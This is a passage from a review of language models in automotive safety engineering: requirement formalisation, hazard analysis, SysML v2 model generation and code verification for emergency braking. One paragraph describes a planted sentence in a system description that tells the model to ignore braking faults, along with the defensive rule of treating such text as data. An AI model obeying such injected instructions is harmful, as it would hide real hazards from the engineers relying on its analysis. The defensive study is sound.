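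| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 varied, six models, first attempt | 2 syntax errors in 450 | 63–83% |

The test sets differ too much to rank the methods, but in every row fewer formulas are correct than valid. High scores on academic benchmarks can also mislead. NL2TL, an older translation method, scored about 96% on benchmarks that replaced the technical terms with placeholders, but 65.2% on the spacecraft requirements. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) explains that such benchmarks leave out grounding, the step that links words to the right symbols. For a braking system, this includes deciding which of several distance signals a requirement refers to.

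### What a logic check can catch

Quansah and Bonnah's 86% is the share of formulas that passed two automatic checks, one for being satisfiable and one for being non-trivial. A formula is satisfiable if at least one possible behaviour of the system complies with it, and non-trivial if at least one doesn't. Both braking formulas pass these checks, including the reversed one. At least 58 of every 100 formulas in the study passed the checks but differed in meaning from the reference.

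A consistency check applies the satisfiability test to a whole set of requirements. Suppose that one requires braking whenever there is danger, and another forbids braking while the driver overrides the system (o):

G(d → b) and G(o → ¬b)

The symbol ¬ means "not". A checker will accept this pair because a car could comply with both requirements if danger and override never coincided. It reports the conflict only after someone adds the condition that they can coincide, written F(d ∧ o), where ∧ means "and".

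Andresel and colleagues tried a similar set of requirements, in which every request must be granted, no request is granted, and some request occurs. Their tool found the conflict. For some rewordings, the language model translated "no request shall be granted" as "no request ever occurs", and the checker again reported a conflict, this time with the requirement that some request occurs. So a consistency check can expose a mistranslation, but only if the wrong formula contradicts another one.

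Some English sentences have no single correct translation. UNECE, the United Nations body that publishes Regulation 152, describes emergency braking as a system that detects a potential forward collision, warns the driver and brakes. That sentence alone does not specify whether the warning must come before the braking, or by how long. LTL can express the order but cannot measure elapsed time, so Ma and colleagues excluded requirements with explicit time limits.

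Signal temporal logic adds times and measured values. With an invented limit of 0.2 seconds, a braking requirement could read:

G(time to collision < 1.5 → F[0, 0.2] b)

The brackets mean that braking must start within 0.2 seconds. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that asks the user about missing values and ambiguous wording before it translates. The tool improved accuracy by about 12 to 14% over the best earlier method on two benchmarks, so asking first seems worthwhile.

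Even so, the paper's main worked example appears to contain a mistranslation. After two questions, the requirement is that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x₂ "will decrease 0.5" for the 30 seconds after x₁ first does so. The printed formula is:

F[10, 150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0, 30](x₂ < 0.5)

Under the paper's definitions, the 30 seconds start at time zero, even though one of the questions was meant to clarify the timing. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ only from 0 to 30 seconds. The formula also replaces the decrease with an upper limit of 0.5. It is still satisfiable and non-trivial, and it looks reasonable.

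### Requirements that nobody wrote

Even with a perfect translation of the braking requirement, the specification can still be incomplete. G(b → d) forbids braking when there is no danger, but a car that never brakes also satisfies it. The specification needs a second requirement that the car brake when there is danger. If that requirement is missing, a consistency check will not detect the omission, because leaving out a requirement cannot create a contradiction. Any behaviour that satisfies ten requirements together also satisfies any nine of them.

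Comparing two versions of a document can help find a missing requirement if the earlier version included it. If neither version covers what the car should do when snow blocks the radar, comparing them won't reveal the omission, and there is no sentence to translate.

Engineers can ask a language model to review the specification, but the evidence that this works is weak. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic judge two sets of requirements against the quality criteria of INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineering. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems experts had identified, and raised false alarms in 11% of cases where there was no problem. The models almost always missed problems of necessity and correctness, meaning requirements that the system doesn't need or that misstate what it does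 need. A reviewer has to know what the system is for to spot these. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. The test was small, with only 13 requirements in one of the sets, and it used the models without special tools or training.

If asked what is missing, a model may well suggest the blocked radar, because engineers have often written about it. Such suggestions take little effort to get and can be useful, but engineers can't tell from them how many requirements are still missing. Finding the gap late is expensive. Shefa and colleagues cite estimates that correcting a requirement costs about 8 times as much during design as at the start, about 100 times as much during integration and testing, and more than 1,500 times as much once the system is in operation. To find the gap early, engineers have to look beyond the specification and ask how the car could hurt someone.

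## Can language models find hazards and rate their risk?

Car makers ask how a vehicle could hurt someone in their hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a procedure that ISO 26262 describes. Engineers take a malfunction, such as braking without cause, and combine it with driving situations, such as a wet motorway with traffic close behind. Each combination that could cause harm is a hazardous event, and they rate it on three scales:

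- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure, or how often the driving situation occurs, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, with a higher number the harder it is for the people involved to avoid the harm.

A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an ASIL, the integrity level for cars. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut that adds the three ratings together. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Events with a lower sum, or a zero on any scale, are labelled QM ("quality management") instead of getting an ASIL, and the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough for them.

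Suppose that the car brakes fully for no reason on a wet motorway. A crash at that speed can kill (S3), people often drive on wet motorways (E3), and the driver behind has almost no time to react (C3). The sum is 9, so the event gets ASIL C. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the driver behind can easily stop in time, controllability becomes C1, the sum falls to 7 and the event gets only ASIL A. These are the levels for all events with severity S3:

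| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The safety goal for the event inherits its ASIL, as do the requirements that engineers derive from the goal. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example of software error handling. For ASIL C, the standard highly recommends only graceful degradation (continuing with reduced functions), while for ASIL D it also calls for independent parallel redundancy. If the rating is too low, engineers can follow every rule for the assigned level and still not make the system safe enough.

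A short program can do the table lookup, but the ratings need judgement because the same fault can be much more dangerous in one place than in another. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. It rates the severity as low in a supervised assembly cell and critical in the home of a person with dementia, who may not respond to a warning.

### The SAFARI test

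*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 3,000 anonymised cases from HARA workshops in the car industry. All the cases concern one malfunction, unrequested drive force or torque from the vehicle, but they differ in the road, weather, visibility, speeds and position of other road users. A model had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk, then rate exposure, severity and controllability. A fixed lookup converted these ratings into the ASIL.

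Two safety engineers independently reviewed every expert answer. They agreed on about 90%, and a senior colleague settled the rest. They were reviewing existing answers, though, and might have agreed less if they had rated the cases from scratch.

The researchers kept 1,000 cases for testing and ran nine models with two kinds of prompt. Both contained the same three solved cases, and one also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

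They report two measures for the ASIL. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's ASIL matches the experts'. It can flatter a model when one answer is much more common than the others, as QM is in this data. Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving each level equal weight. For each level, it combines precision P and recall R, where the cases to find are those that the experts put at that level:

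F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the levels. Suppose that 60 of 100 cases are QM, 20 are ASIL A, 15 are ASIL B and 5 are ASIL C. A program that always answers QM has an accuracy of 0.60. Its F1 is 0.75 for QM and zero for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is only 0.19.

| Method | ASIL accuracy | ASIL macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, solved cases | 0.415 | 0.261 (best) |
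| GPT-5.5, with written reasoning | 0.214 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, solved cases | 0.237 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with written reasoning | 0.533 (best) | 0.247 |
| Fixed rules, no AI | not reported | 0.171 |

Even at the best accuracy, nearly half the levels were wrong. A rating that is too high creates unnecessary work for the company, while rating a dangerous event QM exempts it from the standard's stricter requirements. With solved cases alone, the nine models together gave a QM rating to 14.9% of the events that experts had rated ASIL A, B or C. When told to reason step by step, they gave it to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

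Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy probably jumped partly because the model answered QM more often, and many of the cases really are QM. A company that chose its prompt by accuracy alone could therefore pick one that makes the model miss more of the dangerous events.

The models were least accurate at rating controllability. In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. At 40 km/h, the car would take about three seconds to reach them, and the experts judged that the driver could probably react (C1, ASIL B). The model rated it C3, which raised the level to ASIL D. Here the model overestimated the risk, but the QM figures show that the models underestimated it in many other cases.

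Wu and colleagues also wrote simple rules to compare with the models. For severity, the rules assign S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise use the difference in speed. For controllability, they assign C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is closer than the safe distance, and C0 otherwise. The rules never assign C1 or C3, yet they had a higher macro-F1 for controllability than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. They also beat 12 combinations on severity and five on the final ASIL, but none on exposure. The paper does not report results for a conventional classifier trained on the 1,600 training cases, which would have been a tougher comparison.

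The test included no Claude model and no model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. These models may do better, but a manufacturer would need to test them on its own cases before relying on them. The test also covered only one malfunction, so the results don't show how well models rate the risk of steering or braking faults.

### Do models at least describe hazards well?

Wu and colleagues say that models generally do well at describing hazardous events and identifying the people at risk. Their scores support the claim about identifying people at risk, with 16 of the 18 combinations scoring above 0.93 out of 1. But this task is easy, since the case description already names the type of road user involved.

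The best score for describing the causal chain from the malfunction to the accident was 0.200. A language model marked the outputs from 1 to 5, and its marks agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. If the researchers converted 1 to 0 and 5 to 1, as the published values suggest, 0.200 corresponds to a mark of only about 1.8 out of 5.

In the paper's example, the experts wrote that the car produces unexpected drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle in front. It got the malfunction and the collision right but left out the slope and the distance, both of which affect whether a driver can avoid the crash. However, the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope either. Unless the printed version is abridged, the model lost marks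 for a detail it never received, and some of the low scores may be too harsh.

### Looking for unsafe commands

HARA starts from a malfunction, but a car can also cause an accident while every component works as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was made for such cases. It treats accidents as failures of control, and Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe its four steps:

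1. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car too close to a pedestrian to stop.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of which part of the system commands which other part and what feedback it gets. In emergency braking, the software commands the brakes and receives distance data from the radar.
3. For each command, they look for unsafe control actions, which are the ways in which giving or not giving that command could lead to a hazard.
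4. They look for loss scenarios, the possible causes of each unsafe control action.

The third step uses a fixed checklist. For the command to brake, it could give:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| Given when it causes a hazard | It brakes on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It brakes when the car can no longer stop in time |
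| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian |

In a loss scenario for the last row, the camera might lose sight of the pedestrian for a moment, so the software no longer calculates a danger. Engineers could then require the software to keep braking until the car stops or the driver overrides it.

Hazard analysis quickly becomes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The work is repetitive and follows a clear pattern, so handing it to a language model is attractive.

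### Comparisons with experts

The early studies used models that are now several generations old. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with published expert analyses of emergency braking and of a system that manages electricity demand. When asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had found. When taken through the analysis step by step, it found everything the experts had found and more. The results were best when experts examined each answer before asking the next question, but this took the most time and skill.

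The experts' list was not hard to beat, though, because it had only four entries for the brake command, roughly one for each item on the checklist. Other early results were mixed. According to Siddique's review, one study found useful information in 64% of the responses, and in another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 listed.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o more input, including a picture of the control structure and the list of losses and hazards, all prepared by people. They asked how many of its unsafe control actions and loss scenarios a requirements engineer would accept as valid, and they report high accuracy. The example came from the public STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training. This kind of test also covers only what GPT-4o wrote, so it can't show what the model missed.

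The researchers doubt that language models can rate severity or controllability. They think the models are better suited to suggesting what can go wrong, since an engineer can delete a bad suggestion. The SAFARI results fit this view, at least for the ratings.

In its emergency-braking study, the chip maker Qualcomm reported that language models helped to identify 20% more hazardous scenarios than manual methods did, according to *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025). The extra scenarios are useful only if they include some that matter and that engineers would otherwise have missed, which the percentage doesn't show. Results can be much worse with other methods. Siddique cites a test of four leading models on HAZOP, a hazard analysis used in process plants, in which only 19% to 37% of the generated scenarios were valid.

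*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tests a method in which a language model extracts the sensors, controllers and other control components from a document, and an ordinary program then combines each one with every possible unsafe action. If the model misses a component, the program can't list any unsafe actions for it. Across the models tested, recall of components levelled off at about 92%. Additional extraction prompts brought in more false components, some of which further checks could remove.

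These scores compare the output with a reference answer, which real projects don't have. As Siddique points out, nobody can verify before a system is in use that an analysis has found every hazard. Experienced engineers also divide up the same system differently, so one expert's list is not a perfect standard.

Siddique is more concerned about how an AI draft affects the engineers' own search for hazards. He argues that engineers who start from a draft will tend to think in its categories, spend most of their time checking what it contains and doubt any hazard it lacks. He therefore recommends other arrangements, such as having people finish their own analysis before asking the model for gaps. For emergency braking, an engineer who has already thought about snow on the radar would keep that hazard on the list even if the model never mentions it. The argument is plausible and the precaution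 takes little extra work, but the paper is theoretical, and its figure of 60 to 70% of effort spent on checking is Siddique's estimate.

### Analysing the analysis tool

A tool that helps find hazards can itself contribute to an accident. In July 2026, Tetteh and colleagues proposed in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that developers apply STPA to AI-assisted tools of this kind. The controllers in this analysis include the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer. Their control actions include generating hazards, overriding a failed check and sending the report.

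One hazard they found is that somebody emails a report while the automatic checks still show errors. Their tool therefore blocks the PDF and the email until the errors are gone or an engineer enters a written reason, which the tool records. The engineer can always read the faulty analysis to repair it. Another hazard is that someone tampers with the system description to steer the analysis, for example by adding a sentence that tells the model to ignore braking faults. To counter this, they set a rule to treat the description only as data and report any instructions hidden in it.

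The analysis led to eight rules of this kind for running the tool. Another 21 rules cover how the model should write a hazard analysis. For example, it should not invent standards, and it should consider all four kinds of unsafe control action. To test the rules, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour and scored the responses from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (safe). With the 21 writing rules in the prompt, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, and the share of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80%. A general list of principles about being helpful and honest made almost no difference.

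This is good evidence that specific instructions help, although the researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, and no independent safety engineers scored the responses. Adding the eight rules for running the tool brought no measurable improvement. The researchers expected this, because a single response can't show whether a log or an email block works. That explanation is less convincing for the rule against tampered descriptions, since some test requests contained this kind of attack.

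The tool also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. An ordinary program creates a slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action for every command, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. In one set of runs, DeepSeek-V3 gave eight truncated answers, and the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable". The log records this, but an engineer who reads only the analysis could mistake a missing answer for a judgement that there is no danger.

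The slots also depend on the control structure, which the language model writes. Given the same emergency braking system, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 152 entries and Llama 3.3 70B produced 53. At four entries per command, that is about 38 commands for Claude and 13 for Llama. If a model leaves a command out of the control structure, the tool creates no slots for it and can still show every slot as filled.

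## Can tools check the system models that AI generates?

The control structure in a hazard analysis is a simple system model. To design the braking system, engineers need a more detailed one, which they can write in SysML v2. This is a small version for emergency braking:

```
package EmergencyBraking {
    private import ScalarValues::*;

    port def RadarData {
        out attribute distance : Real;
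        out attribute closingSpeed : Real;
    }
    port def BrakeCommand { out attribute brake : Boolean; }

    part def Radar { port dataOut : RadarData; }
    part def Controller {
        port dataIn : ~RadarData;
        port brakeOut : BrakeCommand;
    }
    part def Brakes { port brakeIn : ~BrakeCommand; }

    requirement brakeInTime {
        doc /* Command full braking when time to
               collision falls below 1.5 seconds. */
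    }

    part car {
        part radar : Radar;
        part controller : Controller;
        part brakes : Brakes;
        connect radar.dataOut to controller.dataIn;
        connect controller.brakeOut to brakes.brakeIn;
        satisfy brakeInTime by controller;
    }
}
```

A part exchanges data with other parts through its ports. The tilde in `~RadarData` reverses the direction, so data leaving the radar can enter the controller. The `car` block lists the parts and connects their ports. Its `satisfy` line records which part must meet the braking requirement.

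In a prose specification, an author can write that "the controller receives the distance" without saying where the distance comes from. In the model, both ends of the connection are named ports that a tool can look up. The requirement is still an English sentence, which the tool stores but doesn't interpret. Engineers can add a formula to it. An example in *SysTemp* by Bouamra, Poisson and colleagues (2025) limits a speed with the constraint `maxSpeed <= 25 [km / h]`.

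A generated model can be wrong in several ways, and they call for different checks:

| Property | Example of a fault | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic conformance: the text follows the rules of the language and every name refers to something | A connection to `controller.distIn`, which doesn't exist | A compiler or conformance checker |
| Internal consistency: the elements of the model fit together | The radar and a camera both send data to `controller.dataIn` | Static analysis, which applies extra rules to the model without running it |
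| Fidelity to intent: the model describes the system that people need | A requirement assigned to the wrong part | Comparison with the requirements by someone who knows the system |

Even a model that is faithful to the written requirements can fail to capture what the people responsible want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) lists omission, ambiguity, conflict and change as reasons requirements differ from that intent.

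### How close do generated models come to a reference?

*A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents SysMBench, a benchmark of 151 short descriptions, each paired with a reference SysML v2 model. The models come from public teaching material, and two annotators wrote the descriptions. A typical model has about 41 lines, and 108 of the 151 concern vehicles and traffic.

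To score an answer, GPT-4.1 splits the generated and reference models into small claims, such as "the car has a part called radar". The benchmark measures correctness by precision (the share of generated claims that the reference supports) and completeness by recall (the share of reference claims that the generated model covers). F1 combines the two, as in the SAFARI test.

Qwen3-32B, the best of 17 language models, reached an F1 of 62% (66% precision, 58% recall). GPT-4.1 made fewer unsupported claims but left out more than half of the reference content (71% precision, 46% recall). Adding the SysML v2 grammar to the prompt made Claude 3 Opus's output look more like the reference text, but its precision fell from 70% to 57%.

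Qwen3-32B did especially badly on some elements that matter for safety. In the scenarios about requirements, its precision was 33% and its recall 45%. In those about ports, it recovered a third of the reference claims. These figures are rough because each category has about three scenarios on average.

All 17 models are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The scoring also has problems that a better model won't solve. A sensible design that divides the system differently from the reference loses points. Every claim has the same weight, so a missing brake command lowers the score as much as a missing colour. GPT-4.1 graded its own answers along with the others.

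Other benchmarks also show that a well-formed model can have the wrong content. In *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026), 866 of 1,088 generated architecture diagrams passed the validity check. When their content was reviewed, the most common faults were elements that nobody could trace to a requirement and important requirements that the diagram left out. *Generating SysML Behavior Models via Large Language Models* (2025) reports over 90% correct grammar, but the average F1 for meaning was 95% for activity diagrams and only 50% for sequence diagrams. Sequence diagrams show who sends which message and when, for example that the driver gets a warning before the car brakes.

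Some of the errors come from details that the language model adds. In an example from *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026), the description says that a project uses requirements and produces a system or part of one. The language model inferred that a project contains its requirements and exactly one system. SysML is based on UML, and UML tools accept such a diagram without reporting an error.

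### Repairing a model until the checker accepts it

The same 151 descriptions served for a different test in 2026. LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, wanted to know whether engineers could load the generated models into an industrial tool. Their program runs a loop:

1. A language model writes a complete SysML v2 model from the description.
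2. SysIDE, a SysML v2 tool, checks it and lists the errors.
3. An ordinary program combines the description, the current model and the error messages into a new prompt.
4. The language model writes a revised version, which goes back to step 2. The loop ends when SysIDE reports no errors.

With four language models, this gave 604 cases. SysIDE accepted 309 of the first attempts (51.2%), and in the end it accepted all 604.

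| Language model | Accepted at first attempt | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41.7% | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 | 41.1% | 1.97 |
| Mistral Large | 39.1% | 1.98 |

One repair brought the total to 84.4%, and two brought it to 94.4%. The slowest case took seven repairs. Longer models did not need more repairs. When an error survived a repair, SysIDE usually highlighted the same text again (155 of 240 times), so the language model had apparently not changed it.

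The study doesn't report the cost in money, but it does report that 1,043 models were written for 604 cases, which means 73% more calls to a language model than single attempts would need. The repair prompts are also longer than the original ones because they contain the whole model and its errors. This is probably a small expense for a model that engineers will use for years.

SysIDE is stricter than a parser, which only checks that the text fits the grammar. SysIDE rejected 60 of the 369 first attempts that a parser accepted. In one example, written for the study, a formula for the size of a wheel uses `tire.height`, but the tyre has only a width. The expression fits the grammar, but SysIDE rejects it because it can't find a feature called `height`.

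LaVoie and colleagues saw 604 successes and no failures, and calculate with 95% confidence that the loop fails in fewer than 0.5% of such cases. The calculation follows the same rule as for test driving, where the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The rule requires independent trials, but these 604 came from four language models working on the same 151 descriptions. If only the descriptions count as independent, the limit is about 2%.

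An earlier loop had done much worse. Bouamra and colleagues, two of whom work at Siemens, tested it with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five descriptions of bicycles and bicycle parts. It produced a system model with correct syntax within five steps for only one description. When an ordinary program supplied a skeleton for the language model to fill in, it did so for four.

The 100% result covers only syntactic conformance. LaVoie and colleagues did not test whether the accepted models match their descriptions, and the loop may accept a bad repair. If the braking model wrongly connects the radar to `controller.distIn`, the language model can correct the name to `dataIn`, but it can also delete the connection. The checker will then accept a model in which the controller gets no data from the radar. The accepted models also contain very few requirements, so the study provides little evidence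 about the links between requirements and parts.

### Faults that compile

A fault in internal consistency is harder to find because the language allows it. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that the compiler accepts. In one, a part's mass has the type "mass" but its total mass has the type "force". Another connects a port that transmits torque to an electrical port.

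The researchers wrote rules for which kinds of port may be connected and which units belong to which quantity. A program then broke these rules in correct system models, and the researchers trained two small language models to repair the faults. Training raised the share of repaired faults from less than 3% to more than 91%. Adding the rules to the prompt without training made almost no difference.

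About 93% of the faults in the data set were wrong connections, which a program had inserted by breaking a known rule. An ordinary program with the same rules could find them without a language model, so the study is better evidence that language models can suggest repairs than that they can find faults. Al-Shami and colleagues acknowledge that engineers' own mistakes may be more varied.

Tools can also miss contradictions between the numbers in a model. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, Henshaw and Ji, 2026) examines a public SysML v2 model of the Apollo 11 mission. The model requires a thrust of at least 34.5 meganewtons at liftoff, but it gives the rocket's first stage five engines of 6,770 kilonewtons each, which total only 33.85 meganewtons. No tool reports the shortfall because nothing in the model relates the engines to the required thrust. To expose it, somebody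 would have to write a constraint that multiplies the thrust of one engine by five and compares the result with the minimum.

A language model that reads such a system model may fill the gap with a guess. Gower and colleagues asked three commercial language models fifteen questions about the reasons for the design. When the prompt added deadline pressure, nine of fifteen answers contained material that the system model didn't support, all of it historically plausible. With records of where each value came from and an instruction to respect them, the language models gave one unsupported answer in 45 trials. Guesses about Apollo may well be right because many people have written about it, but they are less likely to be right for an unpublished brake controller.

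Li, Husung and Wang (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Semantic Alignment and Integration in Collaborative Model-Based Systems Engineering*, point to tools that allow stronger checks by translating SysML v2 models for formal analysis. These tools can check whether a part meets the guarantees that other parts rely on, or whether the system can ever reach a forbidden state. There is little evidence on how well AI-generated models do in these checks. Benchmarks have mostly tested one model or diagram at a time. *A Validated Dataset and Benchmark for Coherent Multi-Diagram SysML Models* (2026) was made to test whether linked diagrams of one system agree, and whether a change in one is carried through to the others.

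### One change at a time

Most projects start from an existing system model and a list of changed requirements. To update the model, Cheng and colleagues apply the same principles they use to compare specifications, with emergency braking as their example. Asking a language model for the whole updated architecture at once proved unreliable, so their toolchain makes one small change at a time, each for a single changed requirement, and checks the system model before making the next. If a check fails, the engineers know which requirement caused the failure.

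Suppose a new requirement calls for a camera in addition to the radar. The language model adds the camera and connects it to `controller.dataIn`, where the radar already sends its data. The toolchain compiles the system model successfully. A static check, `chk_multiple_sources_same_dest()`, then looks for multiple ports that send to the same destination and reports the conflict. The engineers might resolve it with a second port, or with a new part that combines the two measurements.

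One recurring error appeared after all the intermediate checks had passed. When the language model gpt-oss-120b merged its changes into the output file in the last step, it replaced "::" with "." in the import lines. In the braking model, `ScalarValues::*` would become `ScalarValues.*`, and the file would no longer compile.

The toolchain therefore saves every version that passes both compilation and static analysis. If a later output fails, it goes back to the last saved version and reports the failure. Engineers shouldn't ignore that report, because the saved version may lack the latest change, such as an update to the braking system, even though it compiles without errors.

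The toolchain also derives new tests from each change to the requirements. It generates the test inputs and a formal condition that the system must meet, and ties every term in them to a port, state or attribute of the model. For example, if emergency braking must work from 8 km/h instead of 10 km/h, the test generator looks up which attribute holds the car's speed. It then varies only the speed around the new limit, for instance 7, 8 and 9 km/h, and keeps the distance, the weather and the fault-free state constant. If a test fails, the engineer can trace it to the changed requirement and to the attribute.

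A test can be tied to the wrong attribute. For example, the braking model has a `closingSpeed`, which equals the car's own speed only if the obstacle is standing still. A test tied to the wrong speed would still run and be traceable.

Changes also accumulate. Some widen the conditions in which the system must work, such as by adding new kinds of weather, and others narrow them, so the tests have to cover combinations of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. Cheng and colleagues report no success rates for either the model changes or the tests at this stage. They say final validation may still need tests with real hardware and vehicles.

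### A requirement on the wrong part

Suppose that the language model now has to add a requirement for the case in which the radar fails:

```
requirement reportDataLoss {
    doc /* Warn the driver within 0.5 seconds if
           radar data stop arriving. */
}
satisfy reportDataLoss by radar;
```

Suppose also that the radar and the controller can each send warnings to the dashboard, through separate ports. The new lines compile, because both the requirement and the radar exist. No two sources share a port, and the units are right. The lines also pass a check that every requirement has a responsible part. The radar even looks like the natural choice, since the requirement is about it.

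But a radar that has lost power can't report the loss. The controller has to report it, because it is the part that detects when data stop arriving. The last line should end in `by controller`.

Say the car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, and the radar cable fails when the gap is 60 metres. The last data give a time to collision of 3 seconds. After 1.5 seconds the gap is 30 metres and the car should start to brake. If the controller keeps using the last data it received, its calculated time to collision stays at 3 seconds until the crash. The driver gets no warning that emergency braking has stopped working.

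The generated tests can repeat the mistake, since the link directs the generator to the radar's ports. A test might trigger a fault inside the radar, check for a message at the port to the dashboard, and pass. The system needs a test that cuts off the data at `controller.dataIn` and waits for the controller's warning.

A benchmark like SysMBench would count the wrong link as one unsupported claim among perhaps thirty, lowering precision by about three percentage points. A static check could catch the link if engineers wrote a rule that no part may be solely responsible for reporting its own failure, and marked which requirements the rule applies to. This approach would work for this mistake and similar ones, but only after someone had thought of them.

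*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) defines the remaining risk as the probability that an accepted artefact satisfies the formal version of a requirement but not the requirement itself. For requirements in ordinary language, it leaves the final decision to an authorised person, because no computation can determine whether the formal version captures what the requirement means. None of the studies of generated SysML v2 models measures this probability for a real project.

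Gower and colleagues propose keeping everything an AI adds in quarantine until someone other than the proposer has reviewed it. They have not tested the quarantine, and they admit that a reviewer could approve entries without reading them properly. If the reviewer accepts `by radar`, the programmer who writes the controller will find that the list for that part has no requirement about missing data.

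## Can generated control software be proved correct?

A language model may now write the controller, but it can only build on the requirements and system model it receives. Engineers can check its code with a range of tools, and the strictest check is a mathematical proof. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input, but only for the property somebody wrote down.

### Compiling, testing and coding rules

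Compilation is the easiest check to pass. A function that divides the closing speed by the distance, instead of the distance by the closing speed, will still compile.

Tests compare a program's output with the expected output for chosen inputs, so they can't show what happens with inputs that nobody tried. Language models now do very well on such tests. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ten models on 1,006 problems from programming competitions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97.5% when it only had to write code.

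Programmers of cars and aircraft also follow coding rules. MISRA, a widely used set, restricts C and C++ to constructs that are less likely to cause errors, and static analysis tools can check many of the rules. One rule forbids implicit conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. If a program stores a closing speed of −5 in an unsigned 8-bit variable, the value becomes 251, and a car pulling away seems to be approaching very fast.

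Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for checksum code that fully complied with MISRA C++, and none produced it. The analysis tool reported between 13 and 67 violations per program, and 44 of the 155 violations were of the rule on signed numbers. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but didn't compile. The counts make some of the code look worse than it was, since 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. The study also covered only one task, and the chatbots are now out of date. ChatGPT fixed a violation when Umer pointed it out, and a company could automate that exchange.

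*Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes a series of checks on generated code for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The C++ code has to compile, pass static analysis and pass unit tests before it runs in a driving simulator. The language model receives the errors, but not the details of failed unit tests, so that it can't tailor its code to those tests.

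Control code can compile, follow every MISRA rule and pass its unit tests and still be dangerous. For example, a function could brake when the car ahead pulls away, and the unit tests would miss the error if none of them covered that case.

### What a proof adds

To prove something about a function, engineers give it a contract. The precondition states what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition states what must be true when it ends. This C function has a postcondition in ACSL, a contract language for C:

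```c
/*@ ensures \result == 1 <==> distance < 20; */
int brake(int distance) {
    return distance < 20;
}
```

The `ensures` line requires the function to return 1, for "brake", exactly when the distance is below 20 metres. Frama-C, a verification tool for C, can replace `\result` with the expression the function returns. It then has to prove, for every possible integer, that the distance is below 20 exactly when the distance is below 20, which an automatic solver confirms at once. If a language model had written `<=` instead of `<`, the statement would be false at 20 metres and the proof would fail, even though tests at 10 and 30 metres would pass.

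A longer function produces many statements to prove. Each loop also needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and somebody has to supply it. According to *AutoICE* (2025), C code counts as verified only once solvers have proved every statement. Solvers work within set limits, so a proof can fail because the code is wrong or because the proof was too hard to find.

### How often do models succeed?

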